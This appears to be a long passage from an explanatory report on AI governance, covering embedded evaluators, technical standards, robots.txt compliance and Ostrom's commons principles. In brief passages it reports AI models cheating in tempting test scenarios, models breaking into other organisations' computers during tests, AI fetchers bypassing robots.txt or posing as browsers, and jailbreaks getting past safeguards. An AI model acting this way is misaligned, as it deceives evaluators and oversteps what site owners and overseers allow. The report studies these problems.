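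The work still has some value despite the restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its six-person team may publicly disclose the conditions it worked under, so readers can at least judge how far to trust a clean report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme fell short of the pledge.

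The public also has to rely on the evaluator's judgement, even when the evaluator has good access. In a separate review that began before the September promise, METR examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It concluded in November that the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the report harder to check, but said the details would have helped other developers go faster.

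Outside reviews of AI companies may also be understaffed. Anthropic compared its scheme to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them, and that six people would struggle just to keep up with the documents. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

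### Whether developers copy good practice or cheap display

Defenders of voluntary norms hope for a race to the top, in which each developer adopts its rivals' best practices to avoid looking careless. Sceptics reply that developers copy whatever looks good and costs little.

Suppose a reputation for care is worth $50 million a year to any developer. Publishing a safety policy costs $2 million whether or not the company follows it, so careful and careless developers will both publish one, and readers cannot use it to tell them apart. Admitting evaluators who can publish freely might cost a careful developer $20 million in staff time, but a careless one $100 million, because the evaluators would expose faults that drive customers away. Only the careful developer would admit them. If the company can choose whom the evaluators interview and remove findings from their report, the careless developer's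 cost might fall to $30 million, and it would then admit them too.

OpenAI's response to Anthropic fits the sceptics' account fairly well. Altman matched the promise almost at once, which required no sacrifice, but the programme two months later left out much of the access that would have made it informative. Anthropic's terms are stronger, yet it kept the right to remove evidence. Developers have also followed one another in weakening their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

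Some of what developers have shown one another and the public was riskier to disclose. In the summer of 2025, according to OpenAI's account at the time, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Each gave a direct competitor the chance to find embarrassing faults. In late 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI also published figures on how well its successive base models predict text, which companies usually guard closely, and suggested using them to track progress.

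OpenAI faced pressure from government as well as pressure on its reputation. It published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in the week that California sued it over its agents' behaviour, and said that the programme also supported its commitments under a White House accord that leading developers had signed in September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, but a developer that hires an auditor by that date may be more worried about the government than about its standing among researchers.

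Companies find it harder to exaggerate their safety when they are graded on what their models do rather than on what they publish. In December the start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that runs 17 sets of tests on rival models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of the scenarios designed to tempt it, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best at resisting hidden instructions from attackers. Businesses can use these figures directly when choosing a model, so a developer could lose sales over a bad result. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, though Gray Swan says that it pays for the evaluations itself and controls the findings. Developers may also learn to train for the published tests.

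## Technical standards

Gray Swan itself chose the 17 sets of tests in its tracker, and another evaluator might have chosen others and ranked the models differently. A technical standard settles such choices in advance. It is a written specification for a product, test or way of working that many organisations agree to follow. Some standards last because nobody gains by departing from them, while others last only if an outside party demands compliance.

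### Standards that enforce themselves and standards that do not

Suppose two developers, A and B, want their computers to exchange incident reports, and can write them in format X or format Y. The table shows each developer's gain in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A uses Y | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both developers use format X, either would lose $3 million by switching alone, so the standard is self-enforcing. Format Y is self-enforcing too, so developers can get stuck with it even though both would be better off with X.

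Now suppose a safety test costs $3 million to run. Each developer that runs it makes an industry-wide accident less likely, and that lower risk is worth $2 million to each of the two developers.

| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A skips the test | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Developers A and B are each $1 million better off skipping the test, whatever the other does. Writing the test down as a standard doesn't change that incentive. A customer could change it by paying over $1 million more for a tested model, an insurer could cut its premium by as much, or peers could shut untested developers out of something valuable. A written standard helps them because they can name it in a contract and check the result.

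### How a standard is written and paid for

Most technical standards come from committees of interested parties, and nobody has to follow the result unless a law or contract requires it. The best-known publisher is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva, whose members are national standards bodies. Its procedure has four main steps:

1. A national body or committee proposes a standard, and the countries on the committee vote on whether to start.
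2. A working group of experts writes a draft, and the committee comments on it until no sustained opposition remains on important points.
3. ISO sends the draft to all its members for a twelve-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the countries active on the committee approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. ISO publishes the standard and reviews it at least every five years.

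The process usually takes about three years. ISO gets its money from membership fees and sales of its standards, but the largest cost is the experts' time, which their employers pay for.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for websites and browsers, also depends on employers to supply staff. Its *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016) named a chairman from Intel and allotted the group a tenth of one W3C employee's time. Companies that can spare staff for years of meetings therefore have more say than small firms or charities.

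### Internet protocols

The internet's basic protocols, TCP and IP, are rules for splitting data into packets and delivering them. The US Defense Department paid for their development and ordered its own network to switch to them in January 1983, so they did not begin as a voluntary standard. But other networks chose to adopt them because doing so let them reach all the networks already using them. Governments backed a rival set of protocols written through ISO, and for a time the United States required its agencies to buy equipment that supported it. The rival set still lost because it connected its users to far fewer people.

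The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which now maintains the internet's protocols, lets anyone join, publishes its specifications for free and expects working software before it settles a design. But it has struggled to replace a standard that everyone already uses. It published a new version of IP in 1995 because the old one would run out of addresses, and thirty years later only about half of Google's users connected using the new version.

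The IETF has had less success where compliance mainly helps others. Since 2000 it has recommended that each network block outgoing traffic that carries a forged return address, because attackers use such traffic to flood websites. Each network has to pay for its own filter, but the filter protects other networks. Many networks still don't have one.

### Do Not Track

The privacy group that Intel's employee chaired was working on Do Not Track, a browser signal that asks websites not to record what a user does across the web. The signal was cheap to add, and all the main browsers had it by the end of 2012, but honouring it cost sites and advertisers revenue because they earn more from advertising aimed at people whose habits they know. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) set out practices to which a website "may claim adherence", so a site that made no such claim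 broke no rule.

The advertisers also had little reason to negotiate. Their main trade body, the Digital Advertising Alliance, left the talks in 2013 (Consumer Watchdog, *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*). Arvind Narayanan, a privacy researcher who took part, later explained that the talks could have succeeded only if failure had been worse for the industry than a deal (quoted by Secure Privacy). The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few browsers and sites had adopted the full specification.

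Global Privacy Control, a newer signal that works in much the same way, has fared better in California, where the law requires many businesses to obey it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about its failure to do so.

### robots.txt and AI crawlers

A website can place a file called robots.txt at a fixed address to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed it in 1994, and search engines generally complied. They had some reason to, because they needed the sites' cooperation and sent them readers in return. AI assistants weaken that exchange by answering users' questions themselves. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries only 1% of the time.

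Much of the data on compliance comes from TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools for charging AI firms and so benefits from reports of bad behaviour. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) covers the second quarter of that year. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* and PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) report its later figures.

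| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | Share of AI bots' requests that bypassed robots.txt (TollBit) | 13% |
| Late 2025 | How often bots ignored robots.txt (TechRadar) | About 30%; up to 42% for ChatGPT's page fetcher |
| January to June 2026 | Share of AI page fetchers that reached forbidden pages on European sites (PPC Land) | About 15% |
| September to November 2026 | Whether a company's page fetcher asked for robots.txt at all (Chen and colleagues) | Anthropic's did; OpenAI's and xAI's did not |

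TollBit's 2026 figure counts fetchers, not requests, so it doesn't show that behaviour improved. TollBit also treats every visit to a forbidden page as a violation, but OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when a person's question prompts the visit. Google and Perplexity take the same view of their own fetchers. Anthropic says its bots follow robots.txt in all cases.

Chen and colleagues set up two websites and asked each AI service questions about pages on them. They put a tag in every address so that they could match each visit to a service without relying on the bot's self-reported name. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour in 99.9% of its page requests. xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question. Both sites allowed all visitors, so the study shows which companies read the rules but not whether they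 would obey a prohibition, though a fetcher that never reads the file cannot deliberately follow it.

All these fetchers use HTTP, the protocol by which browsers request pages, because they would receive nothing without it. HTTP also lets the operator of an overloaded site ask visitors to wait before trying again, but none of the services followed this part of the protocol, which helps only the site.

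Cloudflare carries traffic for more than 20% of web domains. Since 15 September 2026 it has by default blocked AI training crawlers and page fetchers from pages with advertisements on newly registered sites, according to PPC Land. Site owners can change the setting. This private enforcement needs no law, but it may penalise the more honest companies first, because a fetcher that identifies itself is easier to block than one disguised as a browser.

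### Whether certification changes conduct

A certificate is supposed to reward compliance that would otherwise go unrewarded, by showing customers who has complied. The closest precedent for AI is ISO 14001, a 1996 standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. A certified factory must review its practices, assign responsibilities, plan how to correct problems and undergo regular outside audits, but it does not have to pollute less or break fewer laws. At the time, setting up these procedures and having them audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per factory.

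Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested whether certification improved compliance at 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking the rules. Simply comparing certified and uncertified facilities would mislead, because well-run facilities may be more likely both to seek certification and to obey the law.

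They therefore first estimated how likely each facility was to join, given its size, emissions, inspections, past record, neighbourhood and state policies. They then compared compliance in 2000 and 2001, adjusting for that likelihood and for each facility's record in 1995 and 1996. Certification reduced the time spent in violation by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly a month a year. This is a large effect, since the average facility was in violation 11% of the time, but the margin of error is wide, with the reduction ranging from about one point to 14.

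The correction for selection also rests on assumptions that nobody can fully check. One is that a factory's emissions affect its legal record only by changing how likely it is to join. Potoski and Prakash got the same result without that assumption, but still assumed a particular statistical pattern in the unmeasured differences between factories. Their second study, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others. Other researchers have had mixed results.

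If the effect is real, outside demand probably helped produce it. Ford required its suppliers to get certified, and regulators told Potoski and Prakash that they took a certificate as a sign of commitment. The factories also faced detailed pollution laws, so they knew what a better management system should achieve. AI developers have fewer such rules, so even a well-managed company may not know what it should prevent its models from doing.

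### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, the AI counterpart of ISO 14001, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its systems' risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. According to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard recommends 38 controls, on matters such as data and suppliers, and leaves technical security to ISO 27001. The organisation decides which controls apply and must justify any it leaves out.

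An auditor checks that this system exists and that staff use it. No model has to pass a test, so two certified developers can sell models that behave very differently. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and its models still broke into other organisations' computers during tests the following year. The certificate shows that a company has a documented process, which may help it find and correct such faults, but not that its models are safe.

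Compliance costs money and mostly benefits others, so firms have little reason to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unless customers ask for it. Amazon Web Services and several other large suppliers of AI to businesses have certificates, while BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* reports that certification is less common among companies that use AI only internally. We would expect this pattern if customer demand were the main motive. A reliable worldwide total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to find. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 676,232 certificates for ISO 14001, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards it covers.

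### AILuminate

AILuminate, launched in December 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests a model's answers for 12 kinds of harm, including help with violent crime, hate speech and unqualified medical advice. MLCommons has 24,000 test prompts in each language and keeps half private so that developers cannot train their models on the official test. It uses other AI models, tuned for the purpose, to check whether each answer breaks the test's written rules.

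The grade depends on how a system compares with a reference system, which combines the results of the two best-performing small, freely downloadable models. The table uses the scale in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The last column is based on a hypothetical reference system that breaks the rules in 240 of its answers to 12,000 prompts, or 2%.

| Grade | Rule-breaking answers | Example |
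|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's | Over 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 361 to 720 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than half | 12 to 119 |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers | Under 12 |

In the first published results, four of 15 systems were rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large scored Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output, so the test can detect the effect of a safeguard. But a Good grade means only that a system is about as safe as the reference, and MLCommons warns that the results are substantially uncertain.

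The test is also narrow. Each conversation is one message and one reply, so the test would not reveal a model that gives way after an hour of persuasion or an agent that attacks a website. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good in normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. MLCommons has published a draft jailbreak test and is working on a standard for agents.

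Agreeing on one set of prompts resembles agreeing on a file format, because a score is more useful when rivals have taken the same test. Spending money to improve the score is more like paying for a costly test. Buyers can ask for a developer's AILuminate score, but a developer whose customers never ask has little reason to pay for a better one.

### C2PA provenance marks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. A camera or AI program attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made the file. If someone later alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches. OpenAI attaches these records to its images, and some Google and Samsung phones can also create them.

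Makers of cameras, software and websites all gain by using the same format, so they can keep to that part of the standard without outside enforcement. Platforms, however, lose little by deleting the record of a file's origin, and many do so when a user uploads the file. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with these records to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in the description below the video. Screenshots also omit the record, and someone who wants to deceive people will remove it deliberately. Developers can add an invisible watermark that survives more copying, but a determined forger can use a program that adds neither a record nor a watermark.

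A valid record shows which device or program signed a file, but not that the content is true or the program safe. Even the signature can be misleading, as in 2025, when Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer got a camera to sign an image it had not taken. The marks are most useful to honest publishers who want to prove that a picture is theirs, and viewers can learn almost nothing from the absence of a mark. Adoption is becoming less voluntary because European law requires AI companies to mark generated content in a form that software can read.

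### Shared tests, slow committees and incumbents

Sharing a test can save developers money. If the five developers in the earlier contract each wrote their own $10 million test suite, they would spend $50 million on work that one suite could do. Sharing can also change the incentives. If it cut the cost of the safety test in the payoff table from $3 million to $1.8 million, each developer would gain $0.2 million by testing, whatever the other did, so no customer or insurer would need to insist on it.

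*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists risk evaluations and risk-management standards among the things rival developers could benefit from sharing, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. It also notes that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of their design. A developer with staff on the standards committee could therefore favour a design that suits its own models. ISO 14001 could be suspected of similar bias, because multinational companies had a large part in writing it and it set no limit on pollution. Once a test is in common use, any fault it misses can also go unnoticed in every model tested with it.

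Speed matters more in setting standards for tests than for management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 can go through a three-year procedure without going out of date because it mentions no particular AI ability, but for the same reason it reveals little about a model. A hacking test that took three years to agree would be out of date on publication. Narrower organisations, such as a consortium like MLCommons, a laboratory backed by insurers or the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, can revise their tests faster.

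Slow standards committees are better suited to setting rules that should stay the same for years, such as the format of an incident report or the details a developer must give with a test score. If those rules are fixed, evaluators can replace the tests themselves every few months and buyers can still compare the results.

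## Shared resources managed by their users

A standard can specify how to run a safety test, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can run one. Their time is limited, and when one developer uses it, less is left for the others. The economics of such shared resources developed from studies of pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, which some groups of users ruined and others maintained for centuries.

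### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything he earns from it, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose five herdsmen use the pasture, and an extra cow is worth $100 to its owner but does $150 of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only $30 of the damage, so he gains $70. If all five add a cow, each ends up $50 worse off. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". He proposed private ownership or coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to.

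The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that many real commons are not open to all, because the people who use them have made rules about who may take what. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom 1990) gives the example of Törbel, a Swiss village whose farmers own their fields privately but share the high summer pastures. Under a rule from 1517, no citizen may send more cows to the pasture than he can feed through the winter. The official who enforces the rule keeps half of any fine. Cheating is also hard to hide, because herders count the cows on arrival to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese.

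### The irrigation canals of Valencia

Canals from the River Turia irrigate about 16,000 hectares of farmland around the Spanish city of Valencia, where most farms are smaller than one hectare. Rain is scarce, so in a dry season a farmer might save his whole crop by stealing water. Eighty-four irrigators from two of the canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules, and farmers there have met and revised them ever since.

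Ostrom derived eight design principles from lasting institutions like this one. They apply to Valencia as follows:

1. Clear boundaries. The right to water belongs to particular plots of land, so everyone knows who may use a canal.
2. Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits. Farmers take water in a fixed order, and each may take as much as he needs without wasting it. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need come first. Farmers who receive more water pay more of the upkeep.
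3. A say in the rules. The farmers on each canal elect its chief officer, called the syndic, who must himself farm land on that canal.
4. Monitors who answer to the users. A farmer waiting for his turn can see whether the one before him is taking too long. Guards whom the farmers pay also patrol the canals.
5. Graduated sanctions. A first offence costs little, and penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence.
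6. Cheap ways to settle disputes. The syndics of seven canals hold a water court outside the cathedral every Thursday. They hear cases without lawyers and decide them on the spot.
7. Freedom to organise. Outside authorities accept the farmers' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested organisation, which matters mainly in large systems. Each canal runs its own affairs, and the seven syndics decide together when to bring in the rules for low water.

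Detailed records of fines survive from Castellón, a nearby irrigation area with similar rules. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases, and farmers brought the rest. The rules allowed heavy fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most, depending on the offence and probably on what they could afford. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year did not appear in the records again.

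Ostrom estimates that Castellón's farmers had about 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally, and the book records about 200 thefts, or 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only 3.2%.

Ostrom argues that such small fines work because most farmers will obey the rules as long as they can see that others do too. A small fine shows that somebody is watching, while a harsh penalty for one lapse in a desperate season would cause resentment. Watching also benefits the watcher, who learns whether his neighbours are taking advantage of him.

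### Talking and fining in the laboratory

These cases had lasted for centuries, but Ostrom could not rerun them without the fines or the meetings. In 1992 Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, reported experiments that could separate the two. Eight students each had 25 tokens a round, which they could put into a safe investment paying 5 cents a token or into a shared pool. If the group put *X* tokens into the pool, its total gain compared with the safe investment was, in cents:

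*N*(*X*) = 18*X* − 0.25*X*²

Each student received a share of this gain in proportion to the tokens they put in. The largest possible gain for the group was 324 cents, with 36 tokens in the pool. But if each student considered only their own return and expected the others to do the same, each would put in eight tokens. The pool would then hold 64 tokens and the gain would be 128 cents, or 40% of the maximum.

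| What the students could do | Share of the optimum | Share after the cost of fining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | No fines |
| Pay to fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | No fines |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | No fines |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Without discussion, fines cost the students more than they gained, much as in the punishment experiments described earlier. Discussion let them agree how many tokens each should put in, and fines then helped them keep to the agreement. The groups that chose their own fines did best, but there were only a few of them, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

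Talking alone was enough when people could do less damage. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, notes that groups with fewer tokens to invest quickly reached nearly 100% of the optimum when they could talk before each decision.

### How well the principles hold

Ostrom called her list speculative and had deliberately chosen institutions that lasted. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the list against 91 later studies, which included 77 detailed cases of success and failure. They split three of the principles into two parts each. The table shows how often each condition was present in the cases with enough information to tell.

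| Condition | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Costs in line with benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
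| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Freedom to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common in the successes, with the widest gaps for monitors who answer to the users and for costs in line with benefits. Two forests in Nepal illustrate why accountability matters. In one, the villagers hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards and the villagers had no control over them. By the end of the study, people were cutting too much timber there.

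These figures do not prove that the principles cause success. A community may stop holding meetings or paying guards because its forest is dying. Decline can also lead a community to hire guards. In a study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired them once a forest was in trouble. Some researchers also think the principles are too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, negotiate access to overlapping pastures as the need arises, and fixed boundaries would hinder them.

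Ostrom also documented failures, including the Sri Lankan fishing village of Mawelle. Its fishermen took turns casting large nets from the beach, so that everyone had a fair chance at the best times and places. But the village did not limit the number of nets. When fish became more valuable, people kept buying nets, and wasted their money because the nets mostly lay idle. The law set a limit, but officials under political pressure did not enforce it.

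### Which AI resources are common pools

Much of what people call the "AI commons" is not a common-pool resource in the sense defined earlier.

| Resource | Does use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research and free code | No | No | Public good |
| Attention of open-source maintainers | Yes | Only with difficulty | Common-pool resource |
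| Time of volunteer peer reviewers | Yes | Only with difficulty | Common-pool resource |
| Time of skilled evaluators | Yes | Yes, if they charge or choose their clients | Usually a private good |
| Secret test questions | Yes, because each use risks a leak | Yes | Private good |

An industry's reputation is a looser example, since one company's accident can use up public trust in all of them.

Ostrom's principles are therefore of little use for published research, where the problem is too few producers rather than too many users. Evaluators' time is a borderline case, because an organisation such as METR can choose which developers to send its staff to. If evaluators sell their time, it goes to the developers that pay most, which may not be the ones running the greatest risks. Maintainers of free software have less control over who takes up their time.

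### OpenSSL and the maintainers of free software

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Its code is a public good, but the attention of the people who check it is limited. In early 2014 a large part of the web relied on OpenSSL, yet the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full-time.

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. A volunteer's change, which the project had accepted more than two years earlier, failed to check the length of a message, so an attacker could make a server send back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory at a time, sometimes including passwords or secret keys. About half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

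Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each promised $100,000 a year for three years, a total of $3.9 million. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. Any one of these companies could easily have paid for this before Heartbleed, and would probably have saved money by doing so. Each had left it to the others until they saw how much damage neglect could do.

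The fund could not cover every small project the internet depends on. One of them was xz, a data compression tool with a single unpaid maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years offering him help, while other accounts complained that he was too slow and urged him to share control. He eventually did, partly because he was exhausted, and Jia Tan added a hidden way to break into computers. A Microsoft engineer noticed it by chance in March 2024, before it had spread widely.

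AI has made it easier to exhaust maintainers' attention, because it can now write a convincing security report in minutes. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl used to pay rewards for reports of real security flaws. In 2025 only about one report in 20 described a real flaw, and the project ended the rewards in January 2026.

The sender has the same incentive as Hardin's herdsman. Suppose a report costs $5 to generate, has a 5% chance of earning a $500 reward, and takes the maintainers three hours to check. The sender expects to make $20, while the maintainers spend an average of 60 hours for every genuine flaw. A $30 deposit, returned only if the flaw is real, would turn the sender's expected gain into an expected loss of $8.50. Someone whose reports are right 80% of the time would still expect to make $389. But a deposit would also put off some honest volunteers.

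AI companies have begun to pay for some of the work. In March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million to two open-source security programmes connected with the Linux Foundation. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. The Linux Foundation was one of the partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for its models and $4 million in cash for open-source security organisations.

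The credits pay for finding flaws, and much less money pays for people to check and repair them. When Anthropic announced the project, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. The model can also propose repairs, but a maintainer has to make sure a repair does not break anything else. Glasswing will help maintainers most if reports come with tested repairs and arrive no faster than maintainers can handle them. Funding increases the attention available for this work, but as at Mawelle, the shared resource also needs a limit on how much people take from it.

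### Reviewing duties for AI agents

Scientific journals also rely on unpaid work. AI agents can now write papers far faster than volunteers can review them, and an agent has no professional reputation to protect by doing its share of the reviewing. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, November 2026) proposes that agents that use a shared institution should contribute to it.

Under Törnberg's "evaluate-to-publish" rule, an agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation running it, earns credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions. The operator spends credits to submit a paper, in proportion to the checking it needs. If a paper needs three reviews, the operator might have to supply three. The duty falls on the operator because anyone can copy an agent or replace it with a new one, so an agent that owed work could disappear. The rule is a version of Ostrom's second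 principle, since operators who use more of the shared reviewing capacity must contribute more to it.

Törnberg accepts that operators may collude, or have their agents write superficial reviews, and suggests reviewing the reviews. Newcomers would also find it harder to publish. Agents built on the same model may share its mistakes. An operator can generate as many reviews as it has computing power for, so independent judgement is the scarce resource rather than time. Törnberg therefore recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models.

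Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that partly follows this approach, but he does not report how good its reviews are. He proposes testing the rule by giving two similar groups of agents the same research tasks and making reviewing compulsory in one group and voluntary in the other. Nobody will know whether agents respond to such rules as farmers do until someone runs this test. A similar rule might suit software maintainers, who could require anyone submitting a machine-written report to check someone else's first.

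### Frontier developers against the eight principles

An AI developer that takes a risk has much the same incentive as a herdsman who adds a cow to a shared pasture, since each keeps the gain while others share the harm. Restraint by AI developers is not itself a common-pool resource, however. The table shows how frontier developers score on Ostrom's principles as of late 2026.

| Principle | Position among frontier developers | Met? |
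|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Few companies, easy to identify by the computing power they need, but they cannot keep newcomers out | Partly |
| Fitting rules and fair costs | No shared limits, and a pause costs some companies much more than others | No |
| A say in the rules | Each company writes its own safety policy, and the public has no vote | Partly |
| Accountable monitors | Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, largely on terms those companies agreed to | Partly |
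| Graduated sanctions | Bad publicity and lawsuits, but no agreed penalties | No |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | No shared body hears one developer's complaint about another | No |
| Freedom to organise | Governments encourage voluntary pledges, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals | Partly |
| Nested organisation | Company boards, standards bodies and government institutes exist, but little connects them across countries | Partly |

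The developers' main advantage over Castellón's thousand or so irrigators is that there are far fewer of them. But they can't watch each other's training runs, which take place inside guarded data centres, as easily as irrigators can watch the water in a canal. The nearest equivalent to a farmer watching the canal while he waits for his turn came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. They tested only models that had already been released, so neither could see what the other was training.

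Penalties of a few pennies worked in Castellón because one theft did limited harm and the thief would need his neighbours' cooperation again within weeks. An AI developer's first breach might cause a catastrophe, or might give it such a large lead that it no longer needs its rivals' goodwill. In laboratory experiments, too, communication alone worked less well when people could take more from the shared pool. Developers would therefore need penalties for minor breaches, such as disclosing an incident late, well before anyone did serious damage.

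AI developers could borrow more from Valencia's irrigators than they have so far. If developers paid their evaluators jointly, the evaluators would answer to the whole group rather than to the company being evaluated. A company that broke a shared rule might pay for an extra inspection the first time and lose access to the group's incident reports the second time. Companies could agree to these sanctions by contract, without a new law, but the sanctions would bind only the companies that signed.

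## Industry pledges and self-regulatory bodies

Developers that agreed on inspections and penalties would still need somebody to administer them. Other industries have set up self-regulatory bodies for this, usually after an accident that frightened the public. These bodies write rules for their members and check whether the members comply. A pledge is looser, because each company signs a list of promises and decides for itself how to carry them out.

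### Why rivals police one another

Customers, investors and politicians often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, so an accident at one company damages the others. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that accidents at American chemical companies lowered the share prices of other companies in the industry.

Suppose an accident at one of five AI developers would cost it $10 billion and cost each of its four rivals $2 billion in lost sales and new restrictions. A $150 million safeguard would cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point. That reduction is worth only $100 million to the developer, so it would not buy the safeguard. But the reduction is also worth $20 million to each rival, so the five together would gain $30 million after paying for the safeguard. The rivals therefore have a reason to inspect the developer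 and press it to act.

This reason disappears if customers can tell the developers apart, because rivals may then win business from the one that had the accident. Each rival would also prefer that the others pay for the inspections. Hiding an accident can sometimes cost the industry less than preventing it.

AI developers seem to share some of the blame for one another's accidents. According to the opinion blog AI Central, the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over a series of incidents involving agents. Anthropic had incidents of its own, so the investigation does not show how much OpenAI's incidents hurt Anthropic.

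### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

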